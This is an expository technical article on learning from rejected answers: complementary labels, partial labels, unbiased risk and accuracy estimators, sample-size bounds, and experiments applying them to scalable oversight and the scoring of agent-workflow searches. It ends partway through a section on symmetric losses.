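# Learning from rejected answers: complementary labels, partial labels and scalable oversight

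## What a rejected answer tells a learner

People who check the work of a machine-learning system can often see that an answer is wrong without knowing which answer is right. A cardiologist may be certain that a patient's illness is not cardiovascular and still not know what it is. Complementary-label learning and partial-label learning are two related branches of machine learning that study how much a computer can learn from such judgments, and under what conditions. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give the cardiologist example in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*. They expect AI systems to take on problems that span too many specialties for any one expert to check a whole answer. Each expert can still rule something out, as when an engineer establishes that a bug does not come from their own component.

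Suppose a patient has one of four conditions: (A) a cardiovascular disease, (B) a digestive disease, (C) a neurological disease or (D) cancer. The correct answer is B, but nobody treating the patient knows it yet. An *ordinary label* gives the correct answer, "B". A *complementary label* names one wrong answer, as in "not A". A cardiologist's judgment that A is wrong is a *rejection*, and a complementary label is a rejection recorded as data. A *partial label*, or candidate set, is the set of answers that nobody has ruled out, which is assumed to include the correct one. After the cardiologist rejects A, the candidate set is {B, C, D}. If an oncologist then excludes cancer, it shrinks to {B, C}. Only one member of the set is correct, unlike the labels on a photograph of a dog on a beach, where "dog" and "beach" are both right.

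How much information a rejected answer gives depends on the number of possible answers, K. With K = 2, a rejection is as informative as an ordinary label, since "not A" can only mean "B". With any larger K, it leaves K − 1 answers open, as *Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) noted when it first proposed training on such data. If all K answers are equally likely beforehand, naming the correct one conveys log₂ K bits of information, and rejecting a wrong one conveys log₂(K/(K − 1)). For four answers, that is 2 bits against about 0.42, and for ten answers, about 3.3 against 0.15.

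So a single rejection on a ten-answer question gives little information about the correct answer. Learning is possible because items resemble one another. Suppose a hospital collects one rejection for each of several hundred patients with similar symptoms, all of whom have a digestive disease (B). The doctors will reject A, C and D, but never B. An algorithm that groups these patients together can infer the diagnosis, which no doctor supplied, because B is the only answer never rejected. This works only if the doctors, between them, reject every wrong answer. If nobody rejects D, the data cannot show whether the diagnosis is B or D.

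### Loss, risk and estimators

A classifier is a rule f that takes an item x, such as a patient's record, and returns one of the K answers. A *loss* L puts a number on a mistake. The simplest, zero-one loss, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. *Risk* is the expected loss over the whole population of items that the classifier might face:

R(f) = E[L(f(X), Y)]

Here X is an item drawn at random, Y is its correct answer and E is the average over such draws. Under zero-one loss, the risk is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the risk. We measure a classifier by finding its risk, and train one by searching for an f with low risk. Training usually uses a smoother loss, because zero-one loss jumps between two values and gives an optimiser no slope to follow.

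Nobody has data on the whole population, so both tasks rely on an *estimator*, a formula that estimates the risk from a sample. With ordinary labels, the formula is the average loss on the sample. *Bias* is the difference between the average estimate over many fresh samples and the true risk. *Variance* measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80% and an analyst tests it on 100 ordinary labels, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 4 percentage points, and halving that takes 400 labels. Collecting more data in the same way shrinks the variance but generally leaves any built-in bias unchanged.

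Counting how often a classifier avoids the answer that the supervisor rejected gives a biased estimate of its accuracy. Suppose K = 4 and the rejections fall evenly on the three wrong answers. A classifier that gets every item wrong will still avoid the rejected answer 67% of the time. Much of the theory is therefore about finding an *unbiased risk estimator*, a quantity that is computed from weak labels, such as rejections, and whose average equals the risk under ordinary labels. Removing the bias usually increases variance, which raises the *sample complexity*, the number of examples needed to reach a given error with a given confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, guarantees that 738 ordinary labels put measured accuracy within 5 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. The same guarantee takes more rejections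 than that when there are more than two possible answers.

### Asking about a random option

If supervisors choose which answer to reject, their rejections reflect their habits as well as the correct answers. Ishida and colleagues suggested a way to remove that choice in crowdsourcing, where paid workers label data online. A computer picks one of the K answers at random, and the worker says whether it is correct. A yes is recorded as an ordinary label and a no as a complementary label. Yin and colleagues adapted the procedure for experts. They assume one expert for each possible answer, pick an expert at random for each item, and ask only whether the item belongs to that expert's field.

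The procedure makes the *uniform assumption* true, and most of the basic results rest on that assumption: given the correct answer, each of the K − 1 wrong answers is equally likely to be the rejected one. The derivation is short. The random draw lands on any particular wrong answer with probability 1/K, whatever the item. The supervisor says no whenever the draw is wrong, which happens with probability (K − 1)/K. Among the noes, then, the share that falls on any one wrong answer is

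(1/K) ÷ ((K − 1)/K) = 1/(K − 1).

With 400 digestive patients and the four answers above, each answer is drawn about 100 times. The draws of B get a yes, and the roughly 300 draws of A, C and D get a no.

An analyst can also pool the items that get ordinary labels with those that get complementary labels, without worrying that one set holds the easier cases. The chance of a yes is 1/K for every item, easy or hard, so both sets are random samples of the same population.

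All this requires that replies be truthful and that the label to ask about be drawn at random, regardless of the item. A hospital that sensibly sent patients with chest pain to the cardiologist would break the second condition, because among those who turned out to have acid reflux, a digestive complaint, the rejected label would nearly always be A. Yin and colleagues warn that asking raters for the most plausible wrong answer breaks it too. Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models*, observe that no learning method can work without some assumption about how rejections arise. A random draw at least makes that assumption a property of the data collection instead of a guess about human behaviour. But it also wastes expert time, since the cardiologist spends most of the day turning away cases that plainly belong elsewhere. The assumption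 of a random draw is unreliable where nobody enforces it, and Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026), in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, write that it often fails in practical settings.

### From ambiguous captions to oversight

Jin and Ghahramani's *Learning with Multiple Labels* (2002) studied partial labels, where each item carries several candidate labels and exactly one is correct. Their examples were assessors who disagree and a protein that biologists have assigned to a superfamily but not yet to a family within it. The problem ranges from ordinary supervised learning, with one candidate per item, to no supervision, when every class is a candidate. Their method alternates between using the current classifier to weight the candidates and retraining the classifier on those weights. In one test, on 178 wines of three classes, they added one random wrong label to every item, which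 left a single class ruled out. This gives the same information as a complementary label, a term introduced fifteen years later. The error rate was 4.4%, against 3.7% with ordinary labels and 10% for a baseline that treated both candidates as equally likely throughout.

The problem has since had several names, including "multiple label", "partial label" and "superset label" (Liu and Dietterich, 2014, *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*). Cour, Sapp and Taskar (2011), in *Learning from Partial Labels*, gave what they believed to be the first analysis of when learning is guaranteed to succeed. Their data came from news photographs whose captions list the people shown without matching names to faces, and from television scripts that identify who is in a scene. On 16 episodes of *Lost*, their method misnamed 6% of faces when choosing among 8 characters and 13% when choosing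 among 32.

They also gave a small example in which learning is impossible. There are three possible answers, and every candidate set contains answer 1 and one other. The supervisor sometimes rejects 2 and sometimes 3 but never 1, so the data look the same whether 1 is always correct or never correct. They measure how close a data set comes to this case by its *ambiguity degree*, the largest probability that a particular wrong answer stays in the candidate set with the correct one.

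Ishida and colleagues took up the subject in 2017 for a different reason, to reduce the cost of annotation. Answering yes or no about one class is quicker than picking the right class from a long list. They acknowledged that a complementary label is an extreme partial label, one that leaves K − 1 of the K classes as candidates. They added a proof that, under the uniform assumption and for certain losses, rejections alone give an unbiased estimate of the ordinary risk. They also suggested using complementary labels in surveys on very private matters, where the system could turn a respondent's true answer into a random "not this one" before storing it.

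Yin and colleagues, in a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, used the same mathematics for a new purpose, offering rejections as a means of *scalable oversight*. The meaning of that term has changed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, used it for a problem of limited time. A user could judge an office-cleaning robot well by inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example, so training has to rely on substitutes that are quick to check, such as visible dirt. The paper already listed "noisy hints about the correct evaluations" among the possible remedies and pointed to weakly supervised learning.

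Six years later, the problem was a shortage of competence. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The goal is to produce labels, rewards or critiques that stay reliable even then. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the idea to any evaluator weaker than the system, human or not. The methods are still mostly confined to research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such a protocol in production.

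Several proposals try to extend what a supervisor can judge, for instance by having AI systems argue opposite sides of a question or by splitting a task into pieces that a person can check. Rejection-based oversight works within the supervisor's existing limits, which suits tasks that cannot be split this way.

An annotator who rejects answers to save money could name the right one if the project paid for it, so the project can buy a few hundred ordinary labels and check whether its assumptions hold. When the right answer is beyond the supervisor, there may be nothing to check a reply against except another supervisor's reply. Researchers therefore experiment on questions whose answers they already know. Bowman and colleagues gave non-experts exam and reading questions together with an unreliable chat assistant, and scored them against existing answer keys. Yin and colleagues generated the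 specialists' replies from the answer key, so their experiments test the statistics but not how real cardiologists would reply.

### Three kinds of supervisor

The cardiologist in the example cannot diagnose every patient, but can judge any answer within cardiology and so can recognise a cardiovascular disease whenever the patient has one. The random-option protocol depends on this ability, because the supervisor must say yes whenever A is correct. Many supervisors cannot judge every answer even within their own field, and a result proved for one kind of supervisor need not hold for the other.

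| Supervisor | Reply to the correct answer | Reply to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can confirm and reject | "Yes" | "No" |
| Can only reject, catches every error | Silence | "No" |
| Can only reject, misses some errors | Silence | "No" or silence |

None of these supervisors ever rejects a correct answer; one who does adds a separate fault, noise in the rejections themselves.

If a supervisor is known to catch every error, any answer it doesn't reject is correct, so it doesn't need to be able to confirm answers. A program that tests a small circuit on every possible input and reports any failure is one such supervisor. Most checking is more like refereeing a long proof, where finding a mistake shows that the proof is wrong, but finding none is only weak evidence that it is right. The answers such a referee doesn't reject include both correct answers and errors the referee missed, so the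 lack of a rejection can't be used as an ordinary label in the data. Interpreting it requires knowing the *rejection recall*, the share of a model's wrong answers that the supervisor rejects. If a referee rejects 18% of a model's answers, the model may be wrong 18% of the time with every error caught, or 36% of the time with half of them caught.

The standard theory of complementary labels assumes a supervisor who can both confirm and reject answers. The crowdworker in the model of Ishida and colleagues answers truthfully either way, and so does the specialist in Yin and colleagues. Estimators that use only rejections discard the confirmations, so they would work just as well with a supervisor who rejects every wrong answer and stays silent on correct ones. They remain valid with a supervisor who misses some errors if the misses are equally likely across items and across wrong answers. This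 is a strong assumption, because plausible errors are easier to miss.

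## Measuring a model's accuracy from rejections

Suppose a model answers 900 questions with four options each, and on every question a supervisor rejects one of the three wrong options, chosen uniformly at random. The model chooses the rejected option on 60 questions, so those 60 answers are certainly wrong. Each wrong answer has a one in three chance of being the rejected option, so 60 known errors suggest about 180 errors in total. That leaves about 720 correct answers, for an estimated accuracy of 80%.

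Yin and colleagues put this reasoning into a formula that needs no answer key. Write A for the model's true accuracy and q for the share of items on which it avoids the rejected option. A correct answer always avoids the rejection, because a truthful supervisor never rejects the correct option. A wrong answer avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1), since K − 2 of the K − 1 wrong options differ from the one the model chose. On average, then,

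E[q] = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2)/(K − 1) = (A + K − 2)/(K − 1).

Solving for A and putting in the observed q gives the estimator:

Â = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

In the example, q is 840/900 and Â is 3 × 0.933 − 2 = 0.80. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over fresh samples is exactly A, because it is a linear function of q. It is the zero-one-loss case of a more general identity that the next section uses for training. The estimator depends entirely on the uniform assumption. If supervisors mostly reject far-fetched options that the model would never choose, they expose fewer errors than uniform rejection would, and the estimate comes out too high.

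### How many rejections replace an ordinary label

The share q is a simple proportion, so its variance over n items is E[q](1 − E[q])/n. Multiplying q by K − 1 multiplies the variance by (K − 1)², and substituting the expression for E[q] gives

Var(Â) = (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n.

For K = 4, A = 0.8 and n = 900, the variance is 2.8 × 0.2/900, so the standard error is about 0.025. Counting errors gives the same figure. The number of exposed errors has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 7.5, and each exposed error lowers the accuracy estimate by 3/900, or a third of a percentage point.

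With n ordinary labels the variance would be A(1 − A)/n. Setting the two variances equal shows how many complementary labels match n ordinary ones:

(1 + (K − 2)/A) × n.

At 80% accuracy with four options, the factor is 3.5. It takes 1,050 complementary labels to match 300 ordinary ones, and the 900 in the example do the work of about 257. The factor grows with the number of options and shrinks as the model improves:

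| Options | Accuracy 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 4 | 11 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| K = 10 | 41 | 17 | 11 | 9.4 |
| K = 16 | 71 | 29 | 18.5 | 15.7 |

Yin and colleagues describe K − 1 different complementary labels as equivalent to one ordinary label. This is exactly true when all the labels are for the same item, because together they rule out every wrong answer. When the labels are spread over different items, it takes at least K − 1 of them to match one ordinary label, and K − 1 are enough when the model is 100% accurate.

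The worst case is a weak model choosing from a long list of options. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, each ordinary label is worth 71 complementary ones. A set of 465 rejections would reveal only about 25 errors, and the estimate depends entirely on that count. If the count were 31 by chance, the estimated accuracy would be zero, and a few more errors would make it negative.

### Adding the confirmations

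On 1,200 four-option items, the random-option procedure yields about 300 ordinary labels and 900 complementary ones. Suppose the model gets 234 of the 300 right, which gives an accuracy estimate of 78%, and chooses an option other than the rejected one on 840 of the 900, which gives an estimate of 80%. Yin and colleagues offer two ways to combine these estimates.

Their inverse-variance estimator is a weighted average that gives the less noisy estimate more weight. The weight on the ordinary labels is

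w = Var(complementary) / (Var(ordinary) + Var(complementary)).

The true variances depend on the unknown accuracy, so the analyst uses estimated variances. Here w is 0.52 and the combined estimate of accuracy is 79.0%. Its standard error is 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 and 2.5 for the separate estimates.

The maximum-likelihood estimator looks for the accuracy that makes both counts together most probable. Let S be the number of correct answers in the ordinary set, C the number of avoided rejections in the complementary set, T the remaining items in both sets, and N the total. The estimate is then the solution between 0 and 1 of

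N·A² + ((K − 2)T + (K − 3)S − C)·A − (K − 2)S = 0.

For the counts above, this gives 78.9%. The two methods nearly always agree this closely, because the inverse-variance estimate amounts to one step of Newton's method, the standard numerical search for the maximum-likelihood estimate. Using the same data to set the weight and estimate the accuracy slightly biases the mixture, but the bias vanishes as the sample grows. Setting the weight on a separate sample avoids the bias.

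### Guarantees at a fixed sample size

A standard error describes typical scatter. Yin and colleagues also give bounds that hold with a chosen probability, 1 − δ, at any sample size. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to q and stretched by K − 1, gives

|Â − A| ≤ (K − 1) × √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

For the 900 rejections in the example, this guarantees an error below 13.6 percentage points with 95% confidence. Guaranteeing an error below 5 points takes 738 ordinary labels (see the previous section). With K options, the same guarantee takes (K − 1)² times as many rejections, which is 6,640 for four options and about 166,000 for sixteen.

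These numbers are pessimistic, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance that any proportion could have. With four options, the expected value of q is at least 2/3 even for a model that is always wrong, and it approaches 1 as the model improves, so its variance is small. The empirical Bernstein bound takes advantage of this by using the variance observed in the sample:

|Â − A| ≤ (K − 1) × [√(2q(1 − q) ln(4/δ)/(n − 1)) + 7 ln(4/δ)/(3(n − 1))].

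It gives 10.8 points in the example. The usual large-sample approximation, about two standard errors, gives 4.9 points but has no finite-sample guarantee. The paper's theorem takes the smaller of the two bounds at confidence 1 − δ. But each bound can fail with probability δ, so an analyst who picks the smaller one after seeing the data should halve δ in both.

The error bound for a mixture depends on how the analyst chose the weight. If the analyst fixed it in advance, a Bernstein-type bound puts the 1,200-item estimate within about 5.3 points. If the analyst chose it using the same data, that bound doesn't apply, and a cruder one that adds the separate errors of the two parts allows 11.5 points.

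### Tests on questions with known answers

Yin and colleagues generated the rejections from answer keys instead of collecting them from specialists. They drew each wrong option uniformly at random, which made the uniform assumption true by construction, so the estimator had to be unbiased. The tests could only show how noisy it is at realistic sample sizes.

The experiments used four question sets: ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge; MedQA-USMLE, from American medical licensing exams; GPQA, graduate-level science questions; and competition problems from MATH, converted to five-option questions. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and, for MATH, GPT-4.1-nano. Each run used 300 ordinary labels (120 for GPQA), and the mixtures added K − 1 rejections for each one. The table shows estimated accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation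 of a single run in brackets.

| Benchmark | K | Full answer key | Ordinary labels | Same number of rejections | Inverse-variance mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 78.0 | 78.3 (2.4) | 77.0 (8.0) | 78.0 (1.8) |
| MedQA-USMLE | 4 | 92.7 | 92.9 (1.5) | 92.7 (2.7) | 91.9 (1.1) |
| GPQA | 4 | 59.5 | 64.2 (4.4) | 59.2 (9.4) | 65.1 (3.3) |
| MATH | 5 | 44.2 | 47.6 (2.9) | 48.4 (7.7) | 44.9 (2.4) |
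| MATH, with step-by-step reasoning | 5 | 83.9 | 84.9 (2.1) | 80.4 (5.0) | 83.9 (1.6) |

The mixture's estimate differed from the full-key accuracy by 1.4 points on average, compared with 1.9 for the ordinary labels alone, a modest improvement given the extra data. On MMLU-Pro, adding 2,700 rejections to 300 ordinary labels cut the standard deviation from 2.4 to 1.8 points.

The standard deviations in brackets are calculated from the variance formulas, so they can't be used to check those formulas. The scatter between runs can, but three runs give only a rough measure of it. With 300 rejections on MMLU-Pro, the scatter was 12.5 points, while the formula gave 8. In another test, Yin and colleagues used enough rejections to match the variance of the ordinary labels, roughly 3,400 for MMLU-Pro. Those estimates differed from the full-key accuracy by 2 to 4 points on every row, and four of the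 five were too low. Each error is about one standard deviation of a single run, which is larger than the usual error in an average of three independent runs, but with so few runs this could easily be chance.

They also varied the number of rejections on MedQA from one to twenty per ordinary label. At about three per label, the ratio the random-option procedure produces with four options, a plain average of the two estimates did as well as the optimal weights. The weights made a difference only when one kind of label provided much more information in total than the other. At twenty rejections per ordinary label, the formula puts about 14% of the weight on the ordinary labels.

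Two further datasets were used to simulate expertise divided among specialists. In EDINET-Bench, a model must name a company's industry from its Japanese financial report, and each of the 16 industries could have its own analyst. The original 496 reports yield about 31 ordinary labels and 465 rejections. Estimated accuracy was 19.4% from the ordinary labels (standard deviation 7.1 points) and 10.8% from the rejections (16.5 points). Combining them gave 18.0% (6.5 points), so the rejections improved the estimate very little. With an extended set of 3,269 reports, the combined estimate's standard deviation fell to 2.6 points.

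Rejections did much better on Medical Abstracts, a set of research abstracts sorted into five disease categories. With fewer options and an accuracy near 70%, estimates from rejections alone had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, compared with 1.0 for ordinary labels and 0.7 for the mixture. Yin and colleagues chose this dataset because they knew of no public medical benchmark whose classes correspond to medical specialties.

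They note that real experts might not meet the method's conditions, since experts can be biased or unsure and their fields can overlap. The method also needs a fixed list of options. They suggest that some open-ended problems, such as debugging, can be recast this way, but accept that others can't. If the boundary between right and wrong is unclear, neither kind of label is well defined.

A list that omits the correct answer causes a less obvious error. Specialists then reject every option, and any answer the model gives is wrong. The randomly drawn option matches the model's answer with probability 1/K, but the formula assumes 1/(K − 1) for a wrong answer. On such items the estimator therefore reports an average accuracy of 1/K, or 25% with four options, when the true accuracy is zero. A low number of yeses can reveal the problem. With 1,200 four-option items, there should be about 300 yeses,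 give or take 15. If a fifth of the items had no correct option, there would be about 240. Specialists who wrongly reject cases in their own field would cause the same shortfall, so a low count alone is not enough to identify the cause.

### Rejections as a score for agent search

Yin and colleagues also tested whether rejections can help improve a system. They used two methods that automatically design agentic workflows, which are programs that call a language model several times, for example to draft an answer, criticise it and take a vote. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had one language model write workflows as code. Each new workflow goes into an archive with its score on a validation set, and the model reads the archive before writing the next one. In *AFlow*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) organised the search as a tree. Their method picks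 a promising earlier workflow, has a language model modify it, and records whether the change helped.

Both methods normally score candidates against an answer key. Yin and colleagues replaced that score with one computed from rejections, either the raw share q or the corrected estimate Â. They used 88 validation questions for GPQA and 120 each for MATH and Medical Abstracts, then measured the chosen workflow on 458 or 800 test questions. Both methods beat seven hand-designed workflows on all three benchmarks. For each method and benchmark, however, that comparison used whichever of the two scores had done better. The separate test accuracies, in per cent, were:

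| Benchmark | ADAS, raw | ADAS, corrected | AFlow, raw | AFlow, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 47.2 | 42.4 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| MATH | 88.1 | 84.2 | 86.5 | 86.8 |
| Medical Abstracts | 61.6 | 67.8 | 68.5 | 68.9 |

Yin and colleagues attribute the differences to noise. The correction multiplies the variance by (K − 1)², which they say hurts when the signal is weak, as on GPQA. But the correction also multiplies every gap between two candidates by K − 1, so the noise grows no faster than the signal. The two scores are linear functions of each other, and on the same data they rank any set of candidates in the same order. A search that used only the ranking would make the same choices with either score.

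The size of the score could still matter. AFlow picks the next workflow to modify partly at random, with weights proportional to exp(0.4 × (s − s_max)), where s is a workflow's score and s_max is the best score so far. With four options, the correction triples every gap between scores, which has the same effect as raising 0.4 to 1.2. The search then concentrates more on the workflows with the highest scores, yet AFlow's results differ by at most 0.4 points.

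The large differences are all in ADAS, which has no such formula. There the score can influence the search because the language model reads it in the archive. An agent that avoids 82% of rejections on GPQA has a raw score of 82% and a corrected score of 46%, and the model may propose more radical designs if the archived scores look mediocre. Nobody has tested this, and Yin and colleagues leave a systematic study to future work.

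A simpler explanation is that the raw score did better on two benchmarks and the corrected score on the third by chance. Each search samples its programs from a language model, so even two searches using the same score would find different agents. The validation scores are also noisy. With one rejection for each of the 88 GPQA questions, the corrected estimate for an agent at 45% accuracy has a standard error of about 12 points. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) found that ADAS does not improve steadily from one iteration to the next, and attributed its gains to "lucky" iterations. Running each search several times with each score would show whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

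If the differences are luck, reporting the better of two results overstates what the method achieves. Averaging the two ADAS results gives 44.8% on GPQA, 86.2% on MATH and 64.7% on Medical Abstracts, 2 to 3 points below the better results. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured this kind of inflation in automated model selection. Across 58 classification datasets, choosing by test score instead of validation score added only 0.11 points with two candidates and 0.27 with eighty. The two ADAS runs differ by 4 to 6 points, so the inflation here could be larger.

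It is also unclear how much the rejections guided either search. Even with an answer key, AFlow's validation scores barely separate good workflows. *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* (2026) found that AFlow's five highest-scoring candidates performed almost identically on test questions. On Medical Abstracts, the AFlow search guided by rejections settled on a workflow that reviews the abstract, generates several answers and picks the most consistent one. Yin and colleagues take such structure as a sign that the weak feedback shaped the system's behaviour. But Zhang and colleagues' search arrived at similar voting schemes with ordinary labels, even without a ready-made voting component. A language model may write workflows like these regardless of the scores it receives. The experiment did not include a search guided by random scores, which would have tested this.

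### Asking about the model's own answer

Because the specialists in this protocol can confirm as well as reject, the evaluator can measure accuracy more directly by asking about the option the model chose instead of one drawn at random. If the model diagnoses a digestive disease, the case goes to the digestive specialist, who says whether the disease is digestive.

Let V be 1 if the specialist says yes and 0 otherwise. A truthful specialist says yes exactly when the model is right, so V has mean A. The share of yeses over n items is an unbiased estimate of accuracy, with variance

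A(1 − A)/n.

This is the same variance that n ordinary labels would give, even though a "no" leaves the correct answer unknown. It doesn't depend on the number of options, and the uniform assumption is no longer needed. Measuring accuracy only requires knowing whether the model was right, whereas a question about a random option usually concerns one the model didn't choose.

For a fair comparison, the random-option procedure should get credit for its confirmations as well as its rejections. One random question is then worth, on average,

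1/K + ((K − 1)/K) × A/(A + K − 2)

ordinary labels. With four options and 80% accuracy, that is 0.46, so 1,200 random questions give a standard error of 1.7 points and 1,200 questions about the model's own answers give 1.2. With 16 options and 20% accuracy it is 0.076, and a question about the model's own answer is worth 13 random ones. On the 496 EDINET reports, such questions would have brought the standard error down to about 1.8 points, against the 6.5 of the mixture.

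Measuring a model's accuracy this way requires a supervisor who can confirm correct answers. If the supervisor can only reject, the share of answers they don't reject overstates accuracy unless they reject every wrong answer. Even a supervisor who can confirm answers may start to defer to the model if they are shown its answer every time. Asking them about randomly chosen answers instead doesn't reveal what the model said.

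Another advantage of random questions is that the replies don't depend on any particular model. A hospital can collect them while the specialists are available, before the model exists, and use them to score every later model. Rejections of one model's answers are much less reusable. They are concentrated on the mistakes that model makes most often, so applying the estimator to them would give a biased result for another model.

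With four options and models near 80% accuracy, 1,200 random questions measure each model's accuracy as precisely as 557 questions about that model's own answers. If every model needed fresh questions about its answers, random questioning would take fewer questions in total for three or more models. In practice the break-even point comes later, because models often agree, and a yes about one model's answer shows which of the other models got the item right. If specialists are willing to answer several questions about the same item, they could also continue after each no until they find the correct answer, which would give a reusable ordinary label.

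Collecting rejections in advance is most clearly useful in agent search. Testing thirty candidate workflows on 120 items produces 3,600 answers, and each candidate must be scored before the search can propose the next. Specialists can't reasonably judge every answer as it appears, but a set of their replies collected beforehand can be used to score all thirty candidates without further work from them.

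## Training a classifier with an unbiased risk estimator

The accuracy estimator in the previous section counts how often a model picks a rejected answer, but training needs a smoother loss than a count. With ordinary labels, the usual choice is *log loss*, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. If a supervisor only rejects answers, we don't know which answer is correct, so we don't know which of the model's probabilities is p. We can still compute a number from the rejected answer alone whose average equals the log loss, and the same method works for other losses.

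### Inverting the transition matrix

Take an item x, such as a patient's record. Let η_j be the probability that answer j is correct for that record, and let η̄_k be the probability that the supervisor rejects answer k. The transition matrix T connects the two. Its entry T_kj is the probability that the supervisor rejects k when j is correct, so

η̄_k = Σ_j T_kj η_j, or in matrix form η̄ = Tη.

If T has an inverse, then η = T⁻¹η̄, and the frequencies of the rejections determine the probabilities of the answers.

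Now let L_j be the loss that the model's output would incur if answer j were correct. An analyst can calculate all K of these losses without any label, since they depend only on the model's output. The expected loss on the item is Σ_j η_j L_j. Replacing η with T⁻¹η̄ and collecting the terms for each rejected answer gives

Σ_j η_j L_j = Σ_k η̄_k L̄_k, where L̄_k = Σ_j (T⁻¹)_jk L_j.

L̄_k is the corrected loss for a rejection of answer k. Its average over the supervisor's rejections equals the average ordinary loss for each item, and therefore for the whole population. This identity is called the *risk rewrite*. To train the classifier, a program computes the K ordinary losses for each item, combines them using the weights in column k of T⁻¹, averages the results over a batch and adjusts the model to lower that average. With unlimited data, minimising the corrected risk gives the same classifier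 as training on ordinary labels.

The matrix T doesn't always have an inverse. In the small example by Cour and colleagues from the first section, the supervisor rejects answer 2 or answer 3 but never answer 1. Suppose that when 1 is correct, the supervisor rejects 2 and 3 equally often. When 2 is correct, the supervisor can only reject 3, and when 3 is correct, only 2. A population in which 1 is always correct then produces the same rejections as one split evenly between 2 and 3. The column of T for answer 1 is the average of the other two, so T has no inverse, and no choice of loss can fix this.

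### The loss on a uniformly chosen rejection

Under the uniform assumption, T has zeros on its diagonal and 1/(K − 1) everywhere else. Its inverse has −(K − 2) on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else, which gives the formula in the 2019 paper by Ishida and colleagues:

L̄_k = −(K − 1)L_k + Σ_j L_j.

A short calculation shows that the estimator is unbiased. If answer y is correct, the supervisor rejects each of the other K − 1 answers equally often, so the average of −(K − 1)L_k over those answers is minus the sum of their losses. Adding the sum of all K losses leaves L_y, the ordinary loss.

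Suppose the first of three answers is correct, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their log losses are 0.357, 1.609 and 2.303, which add up to 4.269. With an ordinary label the loss would be 0.357.

| Rejected answer | Calculation | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.269 − 2 × 1.609 | 1.050 |
| 3 | 4.269 − 2 × 2.303 | −0.336 |
| Average | | 0.357 |

Neither rejection gives the right figure on its own, and one gives a negative loss, which is impossible for ordinary log loss. The loss is negative because the model already gave the rejected answer little probability. As that probability approaches zero, the corrected loss falls without limit. A flexible network can therefore keep lowering its loss by memorising the rejections, which leads to the overfitting discussed in the next section. The problem also affects large pre-trained models. *Weakly Supervised Classification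 with Pre-Trained Models* reports that naive use of existing weak-supervision losses degrades performance when fine-tuning a vision transformer.

With zero-one loss, the formula reproduces the accuracy estimator. L_j is 0 for the answer the model chose and 1 for every other answer, so the corrected loss is K − 1 when the supervisor rejects the model's choice and 0 otherwise. Each exposed error in the earlier four-option example therefore counted as three.

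The gradient shows the effect on training most clearly. A typical network scores each answer and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. For log loss, one training step moves each score in proportion to the figures below. A plus sign means the answer becomes more probable relative to the others.

| Label on the item | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label, "1" | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
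| "Not 2" | +0.3 | −1.2 | +0.9 |
| "Not 3" | +0.3 | +0.8 | −1.1 |
| Average of "not 2" and "not 3" | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The average step is exactly the one an ordinary label would produce, but the individual steps are much larger and partly wrong. Rejecting answer 2 raises the score of answer 3, which is also wrong, three times as much as the score of the correct answer. Only a rejection of answer 3, on the same item or a similar one, undoes this. With ten answers, a single step lowers the rejected answer's score by more than 8 units, and the errors balance only after all nine wrong answers have been rejected. Training therefore depends on the model treating similar items alike, so that steps in the wrong direction cancel.

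### From symmetric losses to any loss

Ishida and colleagues did not start from the matrix inverse in 2017. They looked for a complementary loss that penalises the model for favouring a rejected answer, and asked when its average would match the ordinary risk. Write L̃_k for that penalty when the supervisor rejects k. Their proof needs two conditions:

- the penalties add up to a constant, M₁, over all K answers;
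- for each answer, the penalty and the ordinary loss add up to a constant, M₂.

Given a correct answer y, the sum of the penalties over the wrong answers is M₁ − L̃_y by the first condition, and L̃_y is M₂ − L_y by the second. Hence

R(f) = (K − 1) × E[L̃] − M₁ + M₂,

where the average runs over the rejections.

Few losses meet both conditions. Those in the 2017 paper are built from a binary loss ℓ(z), which is large when z is small. A *one-versus-all* loss applies ℓ to each answer's score separately and is small when the correct answer scores high and the rest score low. A *pairwise* loss applies ℓ to the gap between the correct answer's score and each other score. In both cases the binary loss must be symmetric, meaning that ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = 1. The zero-one loss, the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^z) and the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, are all symmetric. Symmetry makes the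 pairwise penalties add up to a constant, because every pair of answers appears once in each direction and contributes 1.

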